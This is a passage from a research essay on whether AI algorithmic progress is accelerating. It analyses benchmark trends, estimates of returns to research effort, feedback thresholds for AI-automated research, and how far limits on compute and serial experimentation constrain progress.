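The benefits were uneven across tasks. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken and one on creative writing. Mathematics and programming gained the most, probably because software can check the answers. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the share of real work that gained little may be higher than 10%.

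A tenfold gain equals 2.3 years of progress at the 2024 rate for pretraining, and a 100-fold gain, the top of the range, equals less than five years. This is far below AI Impacts' threshold, but it is a lot for one idea and seems to be more than the "modest improvements in model size" that Christiano expected from new ideas.

### A jump, a steeper slope or more spending

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the record score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after, but warns that scores before 2023 are highly uncertain. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete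 shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

These figures describe ability, which also improves when developers use more compute. They do not measure algorithmic efficiency by itself. Epoch AI's later list of record scores, taken here at half-yearly intervals, gives a better idea of the shape of the change:

| End of | Record holder | Score | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
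| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

In the second half of 2024, the record jumped by 12.7 points, which would have taken one and a half to two years at the old rate of 6 to 8 points a year. The first reasoning models therefore put the index about 1.1 to 1.6 years ahead of the old trend. Since then, it has risen by about 13 points a year, roughly twice the old rate. No record after o1 beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. Most of the scores have a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, so the differences between the last three half-years may not be real.

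This looks like both a jump and a steeper slope, and a more careful analysis supports that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then repeated this with more data. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't rule out a more gradual change.

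The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at an unusual programming problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reasoning training works best, and other abilities may have improved less.

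The timing also raises doubts about giving reasoning models all the credit. Epoch AI's best estimate for the acceleration is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The record for models without reasoning also rose quickly around then, from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6 a year later, after almost no change in the year following GPT-4. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore be a recovery from an unusually slow year. But the date is only approximate, because the test looks for a single break in the trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method, note that real accelerations might be more continuous. The two groups of models are also not entirely separate. DeepSeek-V3 counts as a model without reasoning, but DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of an early reasoning model.

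More spending can't easily explain the initial jump, because reasoning training was cheap at first. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, while leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining. But spending could explain much of the steeper slope. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as it had for o1's only a few months earlier. If that growth continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which rises about fourfold a year.

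If this temporary growth were the only cause, the index should rise more slowly once the growth ended. The index showed no sign of slowing by June 2026, more than a year after o3. But the companies have not published enough about their spending to show whether the growth had ended by then, and other improvements could have taken its place. Most likely, reasoning models brought a real but modest jump and opened up a new way to use compute, which then raised the rate of progress for at least a year and a half.

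### What data would settle it

A dated list of efficiency gains from one leading laboratory would show more about whether gains arrive evenly or in jumps than any further analysis of public scores. For each change the laboratory adopted, the list would need to include the gain over the recipe in use at the time, the amount of compute at which researchers measured it, and the tests they used. Anyone could then calculate how much of the total gain came from the few largest changes. Repeating the measurements at several amounts of compute would show which gains grow with scale. The laboratory could leave out the methods, and a list that ended two years ago would reveal little to competitors.

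For reasoning models, outside researchers could do part of the work by taking open models of several sizes, trained with the same recipe, and giving each one the same reasoning training. They could then test every model with and without that training, at the same limits on answer length, to separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers and see whether the gain depends on scale. Ho and Berg couldn't do this with published results, because the open model families they considered had too few data points or no clear pair of models to compare. The experiment would cost far less than training a new flagship model, but reasoning training works poorly on small models, so the smallest sizes might show no gain.

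## Whether research effort keeps up as ideas get harder to find

Steady progress can take more and more research effort. Moore's law held for decades, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also finds that research productivity, defined as growth per researcher, has fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms.

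If ideas in AI also get harder to find, algorithmic efficiency will keep growing at its present rate only while research effort grows. AI companies can't multiply their staff every year indefinitely, so progress should eventually slow unless AI systems take over much of the research.

### The Jones model

Economists usually study this question with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI, it is

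improvement per year = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

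The exponent β describes how much harder improvement becomes as efficiency rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed research team produces the same percentage gain in efficiency every year. Any β above zero means that ideas are getting harder to find. At 0.5, for example, the team's annual percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples.

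For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β. If effort grows at rate g_L and efficiency at rate g_A, then λ × g_L = β × g_A, and so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors, so tripling each year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

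r can be high even when research productivity is falling. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is 4.2 doublings, so r was nearly 5. For the US economy, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and 0.25 from its own replication. With an r of 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%.

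The model also predicts how much progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. Suppose efficiency has been tripling each year while effort doubled, and effort then stays constant. With λ at 1, efficiency rises about 11-fold over the next five years, instead of the 243-fold implied by the old trend, and by the end it is growing at only 28% a year. With λ at 0.5, it rises about 24-fold, because the added effort had been contributing less.

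### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors have updated it frequently and estimated how much stronger each improvement made it. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 remains possible.

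For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers, and combined these figures with loose prior assumptions about r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the central estimates and adds one for computer hardware:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Data on progress |
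|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Frequent updates, 2013–2024 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | One average rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average rate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | One average rate |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | One average rate |
| Computer hardware | about 7 | Long-run fall in the cost of computing |

None of the software estimates is clearly above or below 1. The 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and even that assumes the number of authors is a good measure of effort.

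The hardest part of estimating r is probably choosing a measure of effort. For chess, researchers could count the contributors to the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which gives a lower r. Neither count includes work done in other fields. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 after its developers adopted neural networks, which chess programmers didn't invent. Counting people also leaves out the growing amount of compute that researchers use for experiments. Counting money can overstate the growth in effort, because doubling a research budget may partly just raise researchers' pay.

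Bloom and colleagues also had difficulty measuring research effort. In a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, they explain that they left out the falling price of light because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and nobody could combine the data on that research into one series. For software, Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. The data therefore barely constrain r, though they don't show that research is useless.

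### How the measured rate of progress changes r

Estimates for language models have another problem, which is that researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency grows. The table takes four of the rates from earlier sections and shows the r that each implies if research effort doubles every year (an illustrative assumption) and if it triples.

| Efficiency growth per year | What it measures | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
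|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's guess, including post-training | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 pretraining estimate, rounded up | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's test of data and recipes together | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 1.24-fold | The same test, recipes only | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The tripling comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2022 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. They define growth in effort as the average growth of all research inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Nobody outside the companies knows those weights, but they matter little if staff and compute grow at similar rates.

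This figure is rough. A company's headcount includes its lawyers and sales staff, and research effort has probably grown faster in 2026 because AI agents now do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Matching effort to results is also hard. Patel and Han tested public recipes and public data, so the relevant effort is that of the people who produced those recipes and data, not the staff of private AI companies. If that effort grew by only 30% a year, the same 1.57-fold progress would imply an r of 1.7. The 2024 estimate covers progress from 2012 to 2023, mostly before the period of the staff figures. The ratio also equals r only when growth is steady. If effort has recently accelerated and progress hasn't caught up yet, the ratio understates r.

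### When AI systems supply the effort

The value of r matters most if AI systems take over all the research. Suppose they run on a fixed amount of compute, so doubling their efficiency doubles the number of copies that can work. Effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

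Forethought illustrates this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. In both of its examples, a single system needs two papers to double efficiency for the first time. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one example and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
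|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and a 50% increase corresponds to an r of about 1.7. At 1.7, the model predicts that any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total, which implies infinite efficiency. Real systems would reach some limit well before that point.

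Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the fourth takes about a week.

### The case for acceleration

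Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, think r is probably high enough for progress to accelerate. They start from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4, which they consider more relevant to leading AI systems than the other four. They then raise it because better post-training and faster ways of running a model add to the savings from better training, perhaps enough to double r. New abilities that efficiency figures don't capture could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

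They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. They also suggest that past researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, which they could not keep doing if hardware stopped growing. They conclude that an acceleration is decently likely but uncertain. They accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but see no reason to think those limits are only slightly above human ability.

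The two upward adjustments are judgements, and without them the range would be centred below 1. The image-recognition figure measures savings in training, but the argument depends on how many copies of a trained system can run. Epoch AI points out this mismatch and gives more weight to the chess result because the data are better. It regards that result as weak evidence against acceleration.

Training time is another possible obstacle. If every new generation of AI takes months to train, better researchers can't produce successors faster. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a 10-fold gain for training a better model. That seems reasonable, though developers have so far preferred to use most of their gains to build better models.

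### Gains that researchers didn't produce

These estimates of r may also reflect the effects of larger training runs, because the Jones model attributes all growth in efficiency to research effort, including any that comes from using old designs at larger scales.

A rough calculation suggests how large the error could be. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, a developer who only adds compute appears to gain 63% a year, measured against an LSTM. If the 3-fold yearly gain in the table includes this effect, only a factor of about 1.84 is due to research. That lowers r from 1.6 to 0.88 if research effort doubles each year, and from 1.0 to 0.56 if it triples. The 63% is an extrapolation, so the correction could be much smaller or larger.

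Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers this a major flaw in existing estimates. He notes that they also err in the other direction by relying on the 3-fold figure. His own guess of tenfold growth would raise r several-fold. He now thinks an explosion of software progress is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives a chance of about 15% that software would improve 100,000-fold within a year of AI taking over AI research. One reason to keep an open mind is that better data may depend less on larger training runs than better algorithms do. AI systems that could build good training environments might therefore improve their successors without much more training compute.

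### A threshold for feedback

AI can speed up its own development before it replaces human researchers. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this effect must be for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. The condition has three factors:

r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The condition describes a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes researchers more productive, which leads to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, each cycle produces a larger gain than the last.

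Cunningham and colleagues base their calibration on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across released models, raising the index by one point takes about 17% more effective compute. Developers who gain that point through better algorithms instead of larger training runs have made their methods 17% more efficient, and the next improvement is harder to find. With r at 1, research effort must also rise by 17% to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Progress accelerates if a model that scores one point higher raises researchers' productivity by more than 17%. They give this threshold as 15%, which is the same figure expressed as a continuously compounded rate.

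They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

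Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the engineers' own work, but research needs compute as well as labour. If labour accounts for half of research effort, making it four times as productive only doubles the total, which is about 4% per point. Anthropic published the survey with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the score of Opus 4.8 may be the wrong number of points to divide by.

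However, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so the condition may already hold. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on r. The 10-fold growth rate in the earlier table gives an r of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the estimated effect. The 1.57-fold rate raises it to about 37%. But the 10-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. The index has been rising by 13 to 15 points a year, which corresponds to 7- to 10-fold growth in effective compute. Larger training runs account for part of that growth, so efficiency alone should have grown more slowly.

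The relation between compute and the index is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing many different models. Ho, Denain and colleagues warned that this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. If the true effect of compute is smaller than estimated, the threshold should be higher.

In a separate note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about the effect of AI ability on research. The result offers modest evidence that AI development had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but little evidence about how close it was.

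Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. An extra 1% of efficiency found by people would lead to another 0.56% through more capable AI, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3% in the long run.

### Feedback through other fields and through money

Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation leaves out the rest of the economy. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. AI can also help with research in other fields, such as chip design. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these links together. They find that growth accelerates without limit if technological and economic feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

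The strengths of the feedback loops add up, so none has to reach the threshold alone. If the loop through better algorithms has a strength of 0.56, as in the rough calibration, the loops through revenue and hardware would together need to contribute a little more than 0.44. In one simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This is consistent with the finding that feedback is currently too weak, because the simulation starts with software research fully automated.

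Economic feedback is likely to be slower than feedback through software, because companies have to earn or borrow money and then build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI companies mostly spend investors' money, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as current sales.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way and extends it to several laboratories that learn from one another. If two laboratories each have a feedback strength of 0.7, and each benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.4, neither would accelerate alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough to accelerate.

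In Burtsev's model, the threshold would also be hard to notice. Large budgets can produce fast progress without strong feedback. When feedback does become self-sustaining, its effect may at first be too small to distinguish from ordinary progress, especially if each new model takes many months to develop. Self-sustaining feedback can also end once the remaining improvements become hard enough to find. These results are theoretical, and the numbers in the paper's scenarios are illustrative.

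### What AI companies report

The available measurements of AI's effect on research differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect evidence published up to July 2026:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Study of experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | AI tools lowered productivity |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | Self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic's survey of its engineers, April 2026 | Self-reported gain of about 4 times |
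| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines |
| Choosing the next step in AI research, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models |

All of these except the early study, which now serves mainly as a starting point, suggest that AI has become more useful. None measures how much faster algorithms improve. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, particularly if they used to write only the code they needed most.

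A test by METR suggests that AI effort can't yet replace human effort on equal terms. METR gave AI agents varying budgets to speed up NanoGPT training, the task in the public contest described earlier. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress nearly stopped after they had used a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Early gains by humans cost more, roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% increase in speed, but their progress slowed much less as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run on one task. If they are typical, companies can add enormous numbers of AI agents to their research and still get little extra progress once the easy improvements are gone.

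Published capability scores don't show the acceleration that the largest productivity claims would imply. In the Jones model, quadrupling research effort makes efficiency grow four times as fast if λ is 1, and twice as fast if λ is 0.5. But the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as much in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Either the engineers overestimated their gains, or compute and other inputs held back the rest of the work, or better research had not yet reached released models. The last explanation is still possible because Anthropic published its survey only in April and a new model takes months to build.

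## Whether progress would continue without more computing power

If AI systems took over all the research at an AI company but the company got no more chips, three limits could slow its progress. Its researchers would have a fixed amount of compute for experiments. The company couldn't train larger models, and some improvements only help larger models. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so it takes time however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the shortage of compute for experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could make progress accelerate.

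### How labour and experiment compute combine

A fixed supply of experiment compute matters less if labour can replace it. With careful planning, for example, a team may learn as much from fewer experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this production function:

research output = [s × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is labour from people or AI systems, and s is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^s × L^(1−s).

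With a σ of 0.5, equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, the formula reduces to 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82 times the output, and unlimited labour gives only 2 times. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law when half of a job can't go any faster. The table shows output for other values of σ, still with equal weights and fixed compute.

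| Elasticity σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 266 | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1, adding labour alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, which depends on the company's starting ratio of compute to labour. With a σ of 0.5, unlimited labour would raise output 2-fold if the two were balanced at the start, but 11-fold if the company had ten times as much compute relative to labour. AI companies' compute has probably grown faster than their staff. If the two were well balanced a few years ago, extra labour could now help for longer than the balanced case suggests.

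The condition for accelerating progress also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, fully automated research accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. That is hard to believe, because human researchers could then have accelerated progress without AI.

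### Estimates from four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives these conditions and tries to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will use more compute per employee. If a 1% fall in the relative price raises compute per employee by more than 1%, σ is above 1.

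They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, training compute and the rental price of the chips each company probably used. They then estimated σ with two versions of the formula. One measures experiment compute in FLOP. The other counts how many experiments the company could run at the size of its largest training runs, since experiments may have to grow along with the models.

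| Data used | σ, counting FLOP | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but most of these values are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. This overstates the similarity for the version that counts FLOP, because changing how they calculated compute prices lowered σ to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

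The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while frontier experiments grew. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, the largest training runs grow 100-fold, and a company starts spending a larger share of its budget on compute. Relative to wages, a unit of compute is now 20 times cheaper, but a frontier-size experiment is 5 times more expensive. If compute is measured in FLOP, the company has shifted its spending towards the input that got cheaper, as companies do when one input easily replaces another. But if compute is measured in frontier-size experiments, it is spending more on experiments even though they got more expensive, which suggests the company couldn't do without them.

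The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but that would mean the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

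### How large experiments have to be

Past innovations give some evidence on whether experiments must use more compute as the largest models grow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

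Many algorithmic innovations needed little computing power to develop. Training all the models in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation could do today in about three and a half hours. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they gave the same mathematical result more efficiently and so could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still required many chips. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Barnett calculates that capping development at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

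Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, though, the FLOP required grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). If that continues, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But the largest training runs have grown faster, by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. At these rates, the compute used for a typical innovation falls tenfold relative to the largest runs about every four years. This counts against the assumption that useful experiments must grow in proportion to the models.

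However, Barnett counted only successful, published experiments. He left out proprietary innovations, failed attempts, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and most of the later tests that showed it still worked at scale. If OpenAI really used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments, it evidently considered extensive testing worthwhile, though nobody outside the company knows how big the individual experiments were. Researchers with less compute might also have been more careful with it, so the amount they used isn't necessarily the amount they needed.

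Extrapolating from small experiments is the most direct way around the limit. A team that can learn the same thing from models a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's formula allows for this, but a fixed advantage of this kind raises the ceiling only once. To keep raising it, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. These predictions are hardest for scale-dependent improvements, because the gain at one small size is a poor guide to the gain at a large one. Researchers can test several sizes and fit a curve, but that uses more compute and can still fail far outside the tested range.

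Better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new technique halves the compute needed to train a given model, a team can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But companies usually use such gains to train a better flagship model with the same compute, so an experiment at that scale takes as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore don't count ordinary efficiency gains as an increase in the number of frontier-size experiments. The compute savings help most when researchers can learn what they need from models well behind the frontier.

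### Gains that need larger training runs

Even with unlimited experiment compute, a company might not be able to use what its researchers found. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company can train larger models. Real algorithms are unlikely to stop helping so abruptly, but the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute suggests a milder version of this effect.

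If compute stopped growing, the gains from scale-dependent methods that developers already use would therefore stop increasing automatically. Forethought estimates that if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed to reach a given loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and that the switch to transformers produced nearly all of the remaining progress. The estimate uses different totals from those Gundlach and colleagues now publish, so the rough size of the slowdown matters more than the exact figures.

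New methods would probably also be harder to find without more compute. Researchers normally adopt a new method only after it beats a carefully tuned version of the old one. A clumsy first attempt may lose that comparison at a scale where the new method's true advantage is small, but win easily at a larger scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly outperform an LSTM at 2026 compute budgets. More compute per experiment can therefore make up for some lack of skill in choosing and building new methods.

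A future period of fixed compute might not resemble the past with scaling removed. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements available, the sets at higher levels could be much larger. Forethought suggests that automated research at 10^32 FLOP might find many algorithms that researchers at 10^27 FLOP couldn't. This makes the past a less reliable guide, and forecasts based on it could be too high or too low.

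Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large budgets because they had large budgets. Researchers who expected compute to stay fixed would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. This is a reasonable objection to simple extrapolation, but it assumes that enough such methods exist. The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial test because its hardware and target are fixed. Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months, even though contributors could borrow published techniques, and a field that couldn't borrow them might have slowed sooner.

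### A slowdown in compute growth

A complete halt is less likely in the near future than slower growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, estimates what slower growth would do to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. In its long-run formula,

growth in task length = k × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experiment compute)

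where k measures how strongly task length responds to effective compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, task length also grows half as fast.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Agents would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

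The forecast assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research, so it excludes any contribution from AI researchers. In a version that includes human staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, if compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, staff growth would sustain only about 13% of the former growth rate of task length. Neither version estimates the effect of a rapidly growing supply of AI labour.

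To test part of the model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Task length rose with training compute roughly as a power law, though it showed signs of levelling off at the largest sizes. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer. The results support the link between training compute and ability, but don't test the more disputed link between experiment compute and better algorithms.

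Progress in 2025 suggests that AI abilities can improve without a larger final training run. As Anson Ho has observed, models became more capable without much growth in the compute used for training. The year is weaker evidence that researchers can manage with the same number of experiments, because OpenAI's total research and development compute kept growing, by the paper's estimates, and companies were rapidly expanding reasoning training from a small base.

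### Work that has to happen in sequence

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't always make a single experiment finish sooner. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models leave out this limit. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. He imagines sending ever more engineers to a robot factory to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

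A rough calculation shows how waiting limits the benefit of a large workforce. If each round of research takes a week and builds on the last, a team can complete only 52 rounds a year. A larger team can try more ideas in each round and keep the best. If the gains from different ideas follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the expected gain from the best of 10 ideas is about 1.5 standard deviations, and from the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Testing 100 times as many ideas therefore only about doubles the expected gain per round. The benefit would be greater if a few ideas were exceptionally good, and smaller if the researchers kept proposing the same ones.

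Coordination is a separate limit, because large numbers of AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI systems to help greatly at first, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that two physicists who thought as differently as Einstein and Bohr might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

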